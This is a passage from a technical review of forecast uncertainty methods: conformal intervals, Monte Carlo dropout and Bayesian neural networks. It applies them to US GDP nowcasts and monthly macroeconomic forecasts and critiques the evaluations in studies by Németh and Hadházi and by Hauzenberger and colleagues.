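The conformal rule assumes that the next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks among the old errors and itself. If so, it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than 1.5, whatever the model or the distribution of errors. At the 90% level, Zhu and Laptev's noise formula gives a similar interval of plus or minus 1.4. At 95%, it gives plus or minus 1.7, while the conformal rule gives plus or minus 2.4 because the errors have a long tail.

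Under this rule, a 95% interval requires at least 19 held-out errors, and with exactly 19 it depends entirely on the largest. With eight held-out quarters, a finite interval can guarantee at most 8/9 coverage, or about 89%.

The same idea can correct an existing interval. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, measure how far each held-out outcome falls outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if it falls inside. They then widen each new interval by the same quantile of these distances at both ends, or narrow it if the quantile is negative. The corrected intervals can still be wider for some inputs than for others.

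They tested this on ten datasets with a 90% target, using 50 dropout passes through a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They built the raw intervals from the spread of the passes, without adding the noise back. The table shows averages over 50 random splits, with widths in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Dataset | Observations | Raw coverage | Corrected coverage | Raw width | Corrected width |
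|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School test scores | 2,161 | 31% | 91% | 0.75 | 3.10 |
| Power-plant output | 9,568 | 35% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 58% | 90% | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| House prices | 372 | 87% | 90% | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Ship engines | 11,934 | 96% | 90% | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The correction fixed the coverage everywhere but could not make a weak model informative. For the school test scores, an interval that ignored the inputs would have been 3.24 wide, barely more than the corrected 3.10. The correction also used half of the training data, which for concrete strength reduced the share of variance that the network explained from 88% to 81%. When Dewolf and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by calibrating on the training data, coverage fell sharply for some models.

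### Dependent errors and online corrections

The conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. For this reason, Dewolf and colleagues treated all their datasets as static. Economic forecast errors are rarely exchangeable, because large errors cluster in recessions. At the start of a recession, the chance that the next error will be the largest so far is much higher than one in twenty.

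Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to average coverage. An interval that covers 95% of outcomes in eight quarters out of nine and 50% in the ninth has average coverage of 90%. If the ninth quarter is usually a recession, the interval is unreliable when policymakers most need it.

Dependence can also make intervals too wide. Besher and colleagues used the preceding 90 days to calibrate forecasts of daily COVID-19 cases in 11 Belgian provinces. The intervals from both of their conformal methods contained every outcome in the next 30 days, but they were extremely wide.

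Several corrections update the interval as outcomes arrive. The simplest keeps a sliding window of recent errors, often with more weight on the latest ones, and divides each error by an estimate of how uncertain the forecast was at the time. Ensemble batch prediction intervals, which Chen Xu and Yao Xie proposed in 2021, combine such a window with models trained on resampled data, so no observations need to be set aside for calibration. Their coverage is approximately correct if the dependence between errors fades quickly enough. Conformal seasonal pools, from 2026, use past observations from the same point in the seasonal cycle, which would suit Uber's weekly pattern better than seasonally adjusted GDP.

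Intervals calibrated on a sliding window widen with a delay. In the GDP example, the 90% interval uses the second-largest of 19 errors. After one very large error, the second-largest is the old maximum of 2.4, so the interval widens only to that value. It reaches the size of the recession errors only after a second very large error, and a short recession may be over by then.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès also proposed in 2021, adjusts the target after each outcome instead:

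a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(a − miss_t)

Here a is the desired miss rate, a_t is the rate that the forecaster uses to build the interval in period t, and miss_t is one if the outcome fell outside the interval and zero if not. With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 0.1 to 0.055, so the next interval has a target coverage of 94.5%. After a second miss in a row the target is 99%, and after a third the interval becomes infinitely wide. A hit raises the rate by only 0.005, so the interval narrows slowly.

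This rule controls the long-run miss rate for any sequence of outcomes, even if they are not exchangeable. Because the rate a_t cannot go far outside the range from zero to one, summing the updates over T periods shows that the share of misses differs from 10% by at most 0.95/(0.05T). This bound is 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 days but 47.5 points for 40 quarters, which is too loose to be useful. The method therefore suits Uber's daily data far better than a central bank's quarterly data. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the intervals fluctuate more.

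### Monte Carlo dropout in forecasting today

The September 2026 survey by Besher and colleagues shows that forecasters still use Monte Carlo dropout, mainly in fields with plenty of data, such as wind power, electricity demand, traffic flow, rainfall and the price of Bitcoin. Some forecasters combine dropout with a network that estimates the noise variance, so they do not have to assume that the noise is constant.

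Besher and colleagues say that the method needs little computation but is inflexible, underestimates weight uncertainty and leaves little room for prior knowledge. Zhu and Laptev had promoted it as a solution for any existing network, but Besher and colleagues say it applies only to networks trained with dropout.

Forecasters can also get a density with little work from several newer large networks, which are pretrained on many time series and give quantiles for a new series without further training. In the survey's small test on monthly airline passengers, Google's TimesFM-2.5, one of these networks, had the best CRPS, and its intervals contained 11 of the 12 outcomes.

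For economics and finance, where samples are short and tail risks matter, Besher and colleagues suggest quantile regression, Bayesian neural networks when both weight and noise uncertainty matter, and conformal prediction as a correction for complex models. They do not single out Monte Carlo dropout for this field, and none of their examples of its use is a macroeconomic forecast.

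## Nowcasting US GDP growth with both methods, 2012 to 2022

GDP is a harder test than trip counts because the sample is short and the largest shocks come with little warning. In a May 2024 working paper, Németh and Hadházi applied both methods to quarterly US GDP growth, and they describe their results as the first density nowcasts of this series from these algorithms. Their earlier paper, *GDP nowcasting with artificial neural networks* (2023), produced only point nowcasts.

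Their target is the percentage change from the previous quarter, without annualising, so a typical value is about 0.7.

### Three nowcasts per quarter

The inputs come from FRED-MD, a database of 134 monthly indicators that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. The indicators cover output, jobs, housing, orders, credit, interest rates, prices and the stock market. For each nowcast, Németh and Hadházi used the version of the database (its "vintage") available at the time, so the inputs contain no later revisions.

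Németh and Hadházi made three nowcasts for each of the 44 quarters from 2012:Q1 to 2022:Q4, using the data vintages from the first, second and third month of the quarter. A vintage usually ends with the previous month, so the April vintage has no April data and the June vintage covers only April and May of that quarter. To fill the gaps, they forecast each indicator from its own previous value. A more elaborate extrapolation made the nowcasts slightly worse.

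The paper gives growth in 2020:Q2 as −8.22%, but the first official estimate, in July 2020, was an annual rate of −32.9%, or about −9.5% for the quarter. A nowcast of −8.4% is 0.2 points from the paper's figure and more than a point from the July estimate.

### The network and the benchmark

Both methods use the same one-dimensional convolutional network, which applies one set of weights to every stretch of consecutive months. Its first layer reduces the 134 indicators x_t to a few weighted sums, z_t = Bx_t. The convolution then combines the sums from neighbouring months:

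h_t = g(F₀z_t + F₁z_{t−1} + … + F_kz_{t−k} + b)

The network reuses the same matrices F along the sequence, which reduces the number of parameters. The first layer resembles factor extraction in a DFM, except that training chooses B to reduce the nowcast error rather than to summarise the indicators. A penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the entries in B pushes many entries to zero, so the network selects indicators as it trains.

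Németh and Hadházi trained the Bayes by Backprop version on the ELBO, with mean squared error as the fit term, and the dropout version on mean squared error alone. Squared error assumes the noise is equally large in every quarter, and neither loss has a term from which the network could learn when to widen its density.

Each training window holds 200 quarters, starting with 1960:Q1 to 2009:Q4. The next eight quarters serve as a validation set that decides when training stops, and the network nowcasts the quarter after those. The windows then move forward one quarter. As a result, the network that nowcast 2020:Q2 had trained on data ending in 2018:Q1, in which the largest quarterly fall was a little over 2%. The collapse of 2020:Q2 was in the validation set for the nowcasts from 2020:Q3 to 2022:Q2, and first entered the training window for the 2022:Q3 nowcast. In the validation set, its squared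 error would have outweighed the other seven quarters' and largely decided when training stopped.

The benchmark DFM uses only four indicators: manufacturing output, real income excluding transfers, manufacturing and trade sales, and payroll employment. It extracts one common factor, f_t, and assumes that unobserved monthly growth is c + φf_t plus noise with variance σ². Quarterly growth is a weighted sum of five months of monthly growth, with weights of 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so its noise variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, or 19σ²/9. The estimates of σ² range from 0.198 to 0.211, which gives a noise standard deviation of 0.65 to 0.67 percentage points. Uncertainty about the factor adds to that. Total uncertainty is the same in every quarter, so the DFM's density can shift but its width stays constant.

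The comparison therefore changes both the method and the data. A network that beats this DFM may do so because it uses 130 more indicators. Németh and Hadházi restricted the DFM because its computing time rises steeply with the number of series.

### Point accuracy and two quarters of 2020

The table shows each network's errors relative to the DFM's, so a value below one means the network was more accurate. The point nowcast is the mean of the density, and using the median instead changes little.

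| Measure | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error of the DFM (percentage points) | 1.420 | 0.918 | 0.936 |
| Bayes by Backprop, relative root mean squared error | 1.321 | 0.919 | 0.613 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, relative root mean squared error | 0.895 | 0.678 | 0.593 |
| Bayes by Backprop, relative mean absolute error | 1.163 | 1.066 | 0.778 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, relative mean absolute error | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.776 |

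Dropout beat the DFM at all three dates. Bayes by Backprop was clearly worse than the DFM in month 1 and about equal to it in month 2. Its month-1 root mean squared error was 1.88 points, slightly worse than the roughly 1.8 points that a constant forecast of 0.7% would have produced.

The paper's other benchmark, a "naive constant growth model", is easy to beat. Its root mean squared error is 2.8, far above that of a constant forecast, so it probably repeats the previous quarter's growth. Such a forecast misses by 15.7 points in 2020:Q3, which would account for about 70% of its squared error over the 44 quarters. The networks' root mean squared error in month 3 is about 80% lower than this benchmark's, but that is weak evidence of their quality.

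The networks' lead over the DFM also depends on 2020. In month 3, the DFM nowcast growth of −6.84% for 2020:Q2 and 3.07% for 2020:Q3, but actual growth was −8.22% and 7.47%. Its 4.4-point error in 2020:Q3 accounts for half of its squared error over the eleven years. Both networks were within one point of actual growth in both quarters. These two quarters account for 86% of the reduction in squared error relative to the DFM for Bayes by Backprop and 82% for dropout.

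Recalculating from the published figures for the other 42 quarters gives month-3 root mean squared errors of about 0.64 for the DFM, 0.58 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.55 for dropout. The networks' lead over the DFM shrinks from around 40% to 10% for Bayes by Backprop and 14% for dropout. The mean absolute errors are nearly equal, at 0.41 for both the DFM and Bayes by Backprop and 0.40 for dropout. Németh and Hadházi acknowledge that Bayes by Backprop's advantage comes largely from the pandemic recession and that its accuracy is otherwise very similar to the DFM's.

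This dependence explains why such large improvements are barely significant. Suppose two models tie in 43 of 44 quarters, and one has a squared error lower by d in the remaining quarter. The average difference is d/44, and its standard error, assuming independent quarters, is also d/44. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is therefore exactly one, however large d is, and a one-sided test at the 10% level needs 1.28. If the small gains outside 2020:Q2 and 2020:Q3 were the same every quarter, the month-3 statistic would be about 1.35 for dropout and just under 1.28 for Bayes by Backprop. This agrees with the paper, where the only significant improvement over the DFM is dropout's in month 3, at the 10% level.

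The nowcasts for the rebound also depended heavily on the training method. In July 2020, with the same data and architecture, dropout gave a nowcast of 8.56% for the third quarter and Bayes by Backprop gave −1.07%. The standard deviations were 2.83 and 1.23, so each density gave almost no probability to values near the other's centre, and a forecaster using only one method would have seen no sign of the disagreement.

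### What the densities leave out

Németh and Hadházi ran each network 100 times with different random weights or masks, then smoothed the 100 outputs into a density with a kernel density estimator, which places a small bump on each output and adds the bumps up. They did not add noise, so the spread represents only weight uncertainty.

Smoothing does not make up for the missing noise. With 100 draws and a common rule for the width of the bumps, it raises the standard deviation by only about 9%. The width of the bumps is proportional to the spread of the draws, so they are narrowest when the draws agree most closely. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 7%, but the lower end of a 95% band depends on two or three draws. Németh and Hadházi avoid relying on so few draws by placing their bands two standard deviations either side of the mean.

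The dropout rate matters more, and the paper does not report it. *Prediction intervals for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found in simulations that Monte Carlo dropout intervals had the right coverage only at certain dropout rates. Training many networks on resampled data gave roughly the right coverage in a linear test, without requiring a choice of rate. Unless the rate is reported, a reader cannot tell whether a wide band reflects model uncertainty or a high dropout rate.

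Németh and Hadházi report no log score, CRPS, PIT or coverage rate. Instead, they compare plots and list the mean, standard deviation and skew of the densities for two quarters. They say that there are "much fewer standard approaches" to judging a density than a point forecast, and that it is hard to choose a reference distribution. But the standard scores don't need a reference distribution, and the 100 draws are enough to compute the PIT and the CRPS for each quarter.

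In those plots, the DFM's 95% band missed growth in only two of 44 quarters, 2020:Q3 and 2022:Q1. The networks' bands were much narrower than the DFM's before the pandemic and missed growth in "several quarters". The point nowcasts were about equally accurate in this period, so the narrower bands were overconfident.

The DFM's month-3 nowcast for 2020:Q2 was off by 1.38 points, yet the outcome was still within two standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of at least 0.69 points. Outside 2020:Q2 and 2020:Q3, the model's typical error was 0.64 points. A band of constant width therefore suited almost every quarter except the 2020:Q3 rebound, when the outcome fell far outside it.

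### Nowcasts of the pandemic, month by month

The table lists the mean and standard deviation of each network's density for the two extreme quarters, and how many standard deviations the outcome lay from the mean.

| Quarter and outcome | Month | Bayes by Backprop: mean | Standard deviation | Miss in standard deviations | Dropout: mean | Standard deviation | Miss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
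| 2020:Q2, −8.22 | 1 | −0.06 | 0.29 | 28.4 | −0.66 | 0.48 | 15.8 |
| 2020:Q2, −8.22 | 2 | −5.71 | 1.81 | 1.4 | −9.28 | 3.67 | 0.3 |
| 2020:Q2, −8.22 | 3 | −8.14 | 2.66 | 0.0 | −8.43 | 3.15 | 0.1 |
| 2020:Q3, 7.47 | 1 | −1.07 | 1.23 | 6.9 | 8.56 | 2.83 | 0.4 |
| 2020:Q3, 7.47 | 2 | 4.10 | 2.39 | 1.4 | 9.62 | 2.92 | 0.7 |
| 2020:Q3, 7.47 | 3 | 6.78 | 1.78 | 0.4 | 8.36 | 2.43 | 0.4 |

In April 2020, with the economy already in lockdown, both densities were narrow and centred just below zero. The centre is understandable because the indicators in the April vintage stopped in March. But the densities should have been wider, since their standard deviations, 0.29 and 0.48, were smaller than the DFM's estimate of the noise in an ordinary quarter.

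A normal density with dropout's mean and standard deviation has a log score of about −124 for that quarter, and one with Bayes by Backprop's has a score of about −404. This quarter alone would lower the average score over 44 quarters by 2.8 for dropout and 9.2 for Bayes by Backprop, while a well-calibrated density for GDP growth typically scores about −1. The networks' forecasts in the other 43 quarters could not offset that. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.65 would have raised the scores for the quarter to about −45 and −66, which are still very poor.

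In May, when the vintage included April's collapse, the dropout nowcast fell to −9.28% and its standard deviation rose to 3.67. By June the mean was within 0.2 points of the outcome, but the standard deviation was still 3.15. Dropout's band was narrowest when its nowcast was worst. Its other five nowcasts had an average error of 1.1 points, whereas normal densities that wide would imply about 2.4. Five related nowcasts are little evidence, but they suggest the densities went from far too narrow to somewhat too wide.

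The networks' wider densities helped in the 2020:Q3 rebound. The DFM's density has constant width, and its month-3 log score for that quarter was about −20 if its standard deviation was 0.7 and about −11 if it was 1. The networks scored −1.6 and −1.9. A full log-score comparison would therefore have depended on the month. The networks might well have won in month 3 because of this one quarter, but in month 1 a single quarter badly lowers both networks' overall scores.

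### Stochastic volatility or the size of the nowcast

Both networks' bands widened in 2020 and had narrowed again by 2022. Németh and Hadházi conclude from this that the networks learn "the behavior of a stochastic volatility model". That is doubtful, because the loss did not reward this behavior and the training data did not include the pandemic quarters.

A simpler explanation is that dropout's standard deviation rises as the nowcast moves away from the network's constant, as the spread formula for a single dropout layer implies. The constant should be near average growth, and the DFM estimates growth of about 0.7% in a neutral quarter. If this explanation is right, dropout's standard deviation should be a fixed fraction of the distance between the nowcast and 0.7%.

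| Nowcast | Dropout: standard deviation ÷ distance from 0.7 | Bayes by Backprop: standard deviation ÷ distance from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020:Q2, month 1 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 2020:Q2, month 2 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 2020:Q2, month 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2020:Q3, month 1 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 2020:Q3, month 2 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 2020:Q3, month 3 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

For dropout, the ratio of the standard deviation to the size of the nowcast stays between 0.32 and 0.37, while the standard deviation varies almost eightfold. This proportionality explains the narrow band of April 2020 and the wide ones after it without reference to volatility. The ratio depends on the design of the network rather than on the economy. In the one-layer formula, a dropout rate of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.35 if two equal units produce the nowcast, and a rate of 0.5 gives the same ratio if eight do.

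The rule cannot hold all the way down to 0.7. It would give an ordinary nowcast of 1.2% a standard deviation of 0.17, and a band that narrow would have missed about half of the outcomes before 2020, which is more than "several". The spread must have a lower limit, because units whose contributions cancel in the mean still add to it.

The ratios for Bayes by Backprop are less regular. Four lie between 0.28 and 0.38, but those for the first two nowcasts of 2020:Q3 are about 0.7. This is probably because the variance from independent normal output weights depends on the size of the units' outputs, not their signs. In July 2020 the recent data included both the April collapse and the first months of recovery, which pulled the nowcast in opposite directions. The mean stayed near zero while the outputs were large, so the density was wide relative to its mean.

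The networks' bands changed as soon as the indicators did, unlike the variance in a stochastic volatility model of GDP growth alone. That variance responds to past errors, so it would hardly have changed between April and June 2020, before the next GDP figure appeared, and it would have stayed high for some time after the shock. The networks' bands had shrunk to their old size by 2022, although Németh and Hadházi describe growth as persistently more volatile after the pandemic and report that the DFM's accuracy had weakened by then.

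Forecast errors are often larger when indicators are extreme, so the networks' predictive bands may be useful if they widen at those times, even if the widening has nothing to do with learned volatility. A plot of squared errors against predicted variances over all 132 nowcasts would have tested this.

The same caution applies to the skew. Dropout's densities were skewed towards lower growth in all three months of 2020:Q2 and towards higher growth in all three months of 2020:Q3. Németh and Hadházi suggest that policymakers could read the skew as a sign of the likely direction of the nowcast error. In five of the six months, however, the outcome fell on the opposite side of the mean from the long tail. This is to be expected, because most of a skewed density's probability lies on that side, while the tail holds the rare large errors. The exception was April 2020, when the error was in the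 direction of the tail and measured 16 standard deviations.

The sign of the skew may again come from the architecture. One dropout layer with a rate below one half gives a longer tail towards the constant. With dropout in several layers, the random factors multiply, which can give a longer tail away from the constant. In that case a large nowcast gets a skew of the same sign, whatever the balance of risks to the economy. With 100 draws, the standard error of the skewness is also about 0.24, so the values of −0.43 and −0.36 for April and May 2020 are within two standard errors of zero.

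### What 44 quarters can reveal about coverage

Suppose Németh and Hadházi had counted the misses. If a 95% band is correct and misses are independent, the number of misses in n quarters follows a binomial distribution:

P(k misses) = C(n,k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(n−k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k quarters out of n. For n = 44 the expected number is 2.2. The chance of six or more misses is about 2%, and the chance of five or more about 7%. A forecaster who rejects a band after six misses will therefore rarely reject a good one. The table shows how often the same rule would catch a bad one.

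| True coverage of the "95%" band | Expected misses in 44 quarters | Chance of six or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.2 | 2% |
| 90% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 85% | 6.6 | 66% |
| 80% | 8.8 | 90% |

A band whose true coverage is 85% misses three times as often as it should, yet the shortfall would still go undetected in a third of samples of this length. The DFM's two misses are similarly weak evidence in its favour. The chance of two or fewer misses is 3% if its true coverage is 85%, but 17% if it is 90%.

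Only severe overconfidence can be detected in so few quarters. In the worked example, the band that left out the noise covered 63% of outcomes, which means about 16 misses in 44 quarters. The threshold of six misses in 44 quarters corresponds to five in the 32 quarters before the pandemic. The networks' bands fail even this lenient test if "several" misses means five or more, but pass if it means three. The number of misses, which the paper omits, would therefore have been the most useful figure it could give about the densities.

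The three nowcasts for each quarter share an outcome and most of their data, so they provide less information than three independent nowcasts would. A shock like that of 2020:Q2 tends to make several of them miss together. A longer evaluation period would help, but each added quarter leaves less data for training.

### Other scored densities for GDP

No later study appears to have scored Monte Carlo dropout on GDP or inflation with the log score or CRPS. Djupskås and colleagues used artificial curves for their comparison, published in conference proceedings in 2026. The closest study is *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), which uses the log predictive likelihood to score densities for GDP, unemployment and other quarterly series against an autoregression with stochastic volatility. Its listed models do not include Monte Carlo dropout. One benchmark, Amazon's recurrent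 network DeepAR, has a dropout rate of 0.2 but takes its density from a normal likelihood with an estimated variance. The study also leaves out 2020 for GDP and unemployment, and that year produced most of the networks' advantage over the DFM.

The data allow such a test. Mogliani and Simoni (2024), in *Bayesian Bi-level Sparse Group Regressions for Macroeconomic Density Forecasting*, scored density nowcasts of US GDP growth over almost the same period, 2013:Q1 to 2022:Q4, using 122 series from FRED-MD. Their model is a regression, not a neural network. It sorts the predictors into groups and gives both whole groups and single coefficients a positive prior probability of being exactly zero, so that only a few remain active. The densities come from MCMC draws of the full predictive distribution, including noise. Mogliani and Simoni estimated versions with constant noise, with stochastic volatility,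 and with stochastic volatility plus heavy tails or occasional outliers, and pooled them with weights based on their log scores.

Their best pools had a CRPS 25% to 31% lower than that of a one-lag autoregression, depending on how much of the quarter's data the model had. The p-values were 0.01 or less, even though the test period included the pandemic. This may be partly because 2020:Q2 and 2020:Q3 weigh less in an average CRPS than in the root mean squared errors of Németh and Hadházi.

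These gains do not show that the regression beats the networks. Mogliani and Simoni used revised data with no missing months at the end of the sample, and an autoregression is easier to beat than a DFM. A direct comparison would need draws from the networks, with noise added, for the same quarters and data vintages.

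## Monthly US inflation, industrial production and employment: variational and sampled Bayesian networks compared

Németh and Hadházi did not score their GDP densities, so their study cannot show how much accuracy Bayes by Backprop loses on economic data. Hauzenberger, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks for macroeconomic analysis*, report log scores for monthly US consumer price inflation, industrial production growth and employment growth. They forecast the 252 months from January 2000 to December 2020, comparing a network trained by Bayes by Backprop with networks whose weights they sampled by MCMC. The sampled networks had much better scores, but only they allowed the noise variance to change over time. The difference in scores therefore combines the effects of the variational approximation and the constant noise variance.

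### A linear regression plus a network

The sampled model for each series is

y_t = x_t′γ + f(x_t) + ε_t

where x_t holds the predictors, γ holds linear coefficients, f is a neural network and ε_t is normal noise with variance s_t². Hauzenberger and colleagues expect the linear part to explain most of the variation and the network to help mainly in recessions. The network has one hidden layer (they call this version shallow) or three (deep), and each layer has as many units as there are predictors. With 120 predictors, the shallow model has about 14,800 coefficients and the deep one about 43,800. The first forecast uses only about 480 months of data.

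A horseshoe prior makes this feasible. The weight from input j into unit i has a normal prior with mean zero and variance λ_i²φ_ij². Both λ_i and φ_ij have half-Cauchy priors with a median of 1, a 6% chance of a value below 0.1 and a 6% chance of a value above 10. All the weights into unit i share λ_i. If the data do not support the unit, λ_i and those weights shrink towards zero, so the unit's output becomes a constant and stops affecting the forecast. A large φ_ij can keep one useful weight from shrinking. Unlike with the normal prior in the earlier sections, the forecaster does not have to choose the prior's width.

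In an earlier, preprint version of the paper, Hauzenberger, Huber and colleagues (2022) counted the active units in a shallow network with a similar prior. Only one or two units were active in most months, with more around recessions.

The programmer usually chooses the nonlinear function g. Here each unit mixes four candidates, with weights that add up to one: the rectified linear unit, a leaky version that multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, the hyperbolic tangent, and the S-shaped sigmoid. Each candidate starts with a probability of one quarter. In the shallow network the data barely changed these probabilities, which ended between 23.7% and 26.6%. In the deep network's last hidden layer, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent together had more than 90% of the probability.

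The last component is stochastic volatility. The log of the noise variance follows

log s_t² = μ + ρ(log s_{t−1}² − μ) + u_t

where μ is its long-run level, ρ is its persistence and u_t is a normal shock. The prior for ρ favours values close to one, so a rise in the variance fades slowly.

### Sampling the weights

Hauzenberger and colleagues estimate the model with a Gibbs sampler, a form of MCMC that updates one block of unknowns at a time and holds the others fixed. Each iteration has five steps:

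1. Draw the linear coefficients and the output weights together from a normal distribution.
2. Draw the scales of the horseshoe prior.
3. Draw the hidden-layer weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.
4. Draw which of the four nonlinear functions applies, giving more probability to functions that fit the data better.
5. Draw the path of the noise variance and the parameters μ and ρ.

Step 1 is easy because the model is a linear regression once the hidden units' outputs are known. The regression weights each month by 1/s_t², where s_t is the noise standard deviation, so a month with ten times the usual s_t counts for a hundredth as much as an ordinary one. Stochastic volatility therefore keeps a month such as April 2020 from dominating the coefficients, in addition to widening the density.

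Step 3 is the hard part. The sampler gives a column of weights w a random momentum r and defines an energy,

H(w,r) = −log p(w|rest) + ½ r′r

It then moves w in small steps, using the slope of the log posterior. With exact arithmetic and infinitely small steps, H would stay constant and the sampler could accept every move. Finite steps introduce an error in H, so the sampler accepts the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), which keeps the draws correct in the long run.

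The sampler runs for 20,000 iterations and discards the first 10,000. Hauzenberger and colleagues report that one estimation takes less than an hour on a standard desktop computer. Re-estimating the model every month for three series requires 756 estimations, which could take up to a month on one machine. The running time is negligible for a central bank that makes one forecast a month.

The earlier version reports reassuring diagnostics for the sampler. For the monthly series, the median inefficiency factor, the number of draws that carry as much information as one independent draw, was between 1.0 and 1.6. The factor exceeded 3 for the worst tenth of the industrial production weights, so 10,000 draws were equivalent to about 3,000 independent draws or fewer.

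Hauzenberger and colleagues also tested the design on artificial inflation data in which the effect of a tight labour market changes abruptly. The slope on the log of labour market tightness is 0.22 in a slack market and 4.12 once tightness passes a threshold, which happens about 15% of the time. Across 20 simulated series of 350 months, shallow networks with 10 to 13 units and flexible functions recovered the relationship best, and a third layer made the fit worse. The test measured only how well each network recovered the average outcome within the sample, not how accurate its predictive densities were.

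### Scores for 252 monthly forecasts

The predictors come from FRED-MD, the monthly database used for the GDP nowcasts. Hauzenberger and colleagues forecast each series one month ahead from the previous month's values. They tried three sets of predictors: the series' own last value, that value plus the first eight principal components (weighted sums that capture as much of the variables' common movement as possible), and all 120 variables. The benchmark is a linear regression on the eight components, with a horseshoe prior and stochastic volatility.

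The table shows each model's average log score with all 120 predictors, minus the benchmark's. A difference of 0.16 means that the model typically put 17% more probability near the outcome than the benchmark did.

| Model | Stochastic volatility | Inflation | Industrial production | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled networks (six versions) | Yes | 0.08 to 0.09 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
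| LASSO (linear regression that sets some coefficients to zero) | Yes | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Bayesian sum of regression trees | Yes | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Bayes by Backprop | No | −0.12 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Random forest (average of many regression trees) | No | −0.01 | −0.07 | −2.49 |
| Elastic net (a relative of LASSO) | No | −0.21 | −1.75 | −5.56 |

All three models without stochastic volatility scored below the benchmark on every series. Of the nine results for models with stochastic volatility, only one is negative. The results therefore divide according to how the models treat noise, and both groups include networks and simpler models.

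The sampled networks' gains are significant at the 5% level for inflation and industrial production and at the 10% level for employment. The six versions, which differ in depth and nonlinear function, score almost the same. For inflation, the deep network often explained more than 1.5 times as much of the in-sample variation as the linear model, yet its density forecasts were no better than the shallow network's.

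The earlier version includes a linear regression on all 120 predictors, also with a horseshoe prior and stochastic volatility. It scored 0.08 for inflation, 0.12 for industrial production and 0.10 for employment against the same benchmark. For inflation, nearly all of the networks' gain comes from using more predictors in a linear model. For employment, where the network seems to matter most, a model with no predictors scored 0.28, about 70% to 80% of the networks' gain. That model treats the series as a slow trend plus noise and lets both variances change.

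The networks' point forecasts were 6% to 7% more accurate than the benchmark's for inflation, 2% to 3% more accurate for industrial production and slightly less accurate for employment. The gain in density accuracy for employment therefore comes from the width and shape of the densities.

### The Bayes by Backprop network

The network trained by Bayes by Backprop uses rectified linear units. Slides by the same researchers, *Enhanced Bayesian Neural Networks for Macroeconomics and Finance*, describe its prior as a mix of two normal distributions with variances of 3 and 0.0025, the kind of prior Blundell and colleagues recommended. Training ran for 1,000 passes through the data, with mean squared error as the fit term. Hauzenberger and colleagues chose the network's settings by the accuracy of point forecasts over the 24 months before the test period, so neither training nor the choice of settings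 rewarded a density of the right width.

This network's predictive densities scored below the benchmark's in all nine combinations of series and predictors. Its point forecasts were respectable, however, with root mean squared errors relative to the benchmark of 1.03 for inflation, 0.93 for industrial production and 1.01 for employment when it used all predictors. For industrial production, its point forecasts were more accurate than those of any sampled network, but its density score was still 0.57 lower.

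### The same networks with constant noise

Hauzenberger and colleagues repeated the exercise without stochastic volatility in the sampled networks. The next table compares the results for the sampled shallow network with rectified linear units to those for Bayes by Backprop, which uses the same nonlinear function.

| Series | Predictors | Sampled, stochastic volatility | Sampled, constant noise | Bayes by Backprop |
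|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Own last value | −0.02 | −0.26 | −0.19 |
| Inflation | Eight components | 0.01 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| Inflation | All 120 | 0.08 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Industrial production | Own last value | 0.08 | −0.89 | −0.81 |
| Industrial production | Eight components | 0.06 | −1.38 | −0.46 |
| Industrial production | All 120 | 0.16 | −0.63 | −0.41 |
| Employment | Own last value | 0.27 | −5.26 | −0.96 |
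| Employment | Eight components | 0.30 | −9.28 | −0.59 |
| Employment | All 120 | 0.36 | −6.05 | −0.87 |

With constant noise, the sampled network does worse than the benchmark in all nine settings and worse than Bayes by Backprop in eight. Across the six sampled versions and nine settings, Bayes by Backprop does better in 44 of 54 comparisons. MCMC therefore has no general advantage over the variational approximation when both assume constant noise.

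The exception is inflation with all 120 predictors, where the gap between the sampled network with stochastic volatility and Bayes by Backprop is 0.20. Switching off stochastic volatility accounts for 0.15 of this, leaving 0.05. Less accurate point forecasts explain most of the remainder. If both densities are normal with a suitable constant width, a root mean squared error higher by a factor r produces a gap of log r, which here is log(1.03/0.99) = 0.04.

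The remainder includes the effects of the approximation, the two networks' different priors and the sampled network's separate linear part. The loss from the approximation can be no larger than the remainder unless the other differences helped Bayes by Backprop and offset some of that loss. For inflation, the series the pandemic disturbed least, the remainder ranges from 0.05 against Bayes by Backprop to 0.09 in its favour.

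Constant noise also made the sampled networks' point forecasts worse. For industrial production with eight components, their errors rose from about the benchmark's level to between 24% and 40% above it. This is consistent with the weighting in step 1 of the sampler, since without stochastic volatility the extreme months of 2020 get the same weight as other months when the model forecasts the rest of that year.

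### April 2020

US employment fell by about 14% in April 2020, while an ordinary monthly change is a few tenths of a percent, so scores near −6 for employment do not reflect a typical month. The table shows the log score that a normal density centred on zero gets for April 2020, and how much that month alone contributes to an average over 252 months.

| Standard deviation of the density (percentage points) | Log score for April 2020 | Contribution to the 252-month average |
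|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1,568 | −6.2 |
| 0.3 | −1,089 | −4.3 |
| 0.5 | −392 | −1.6 |
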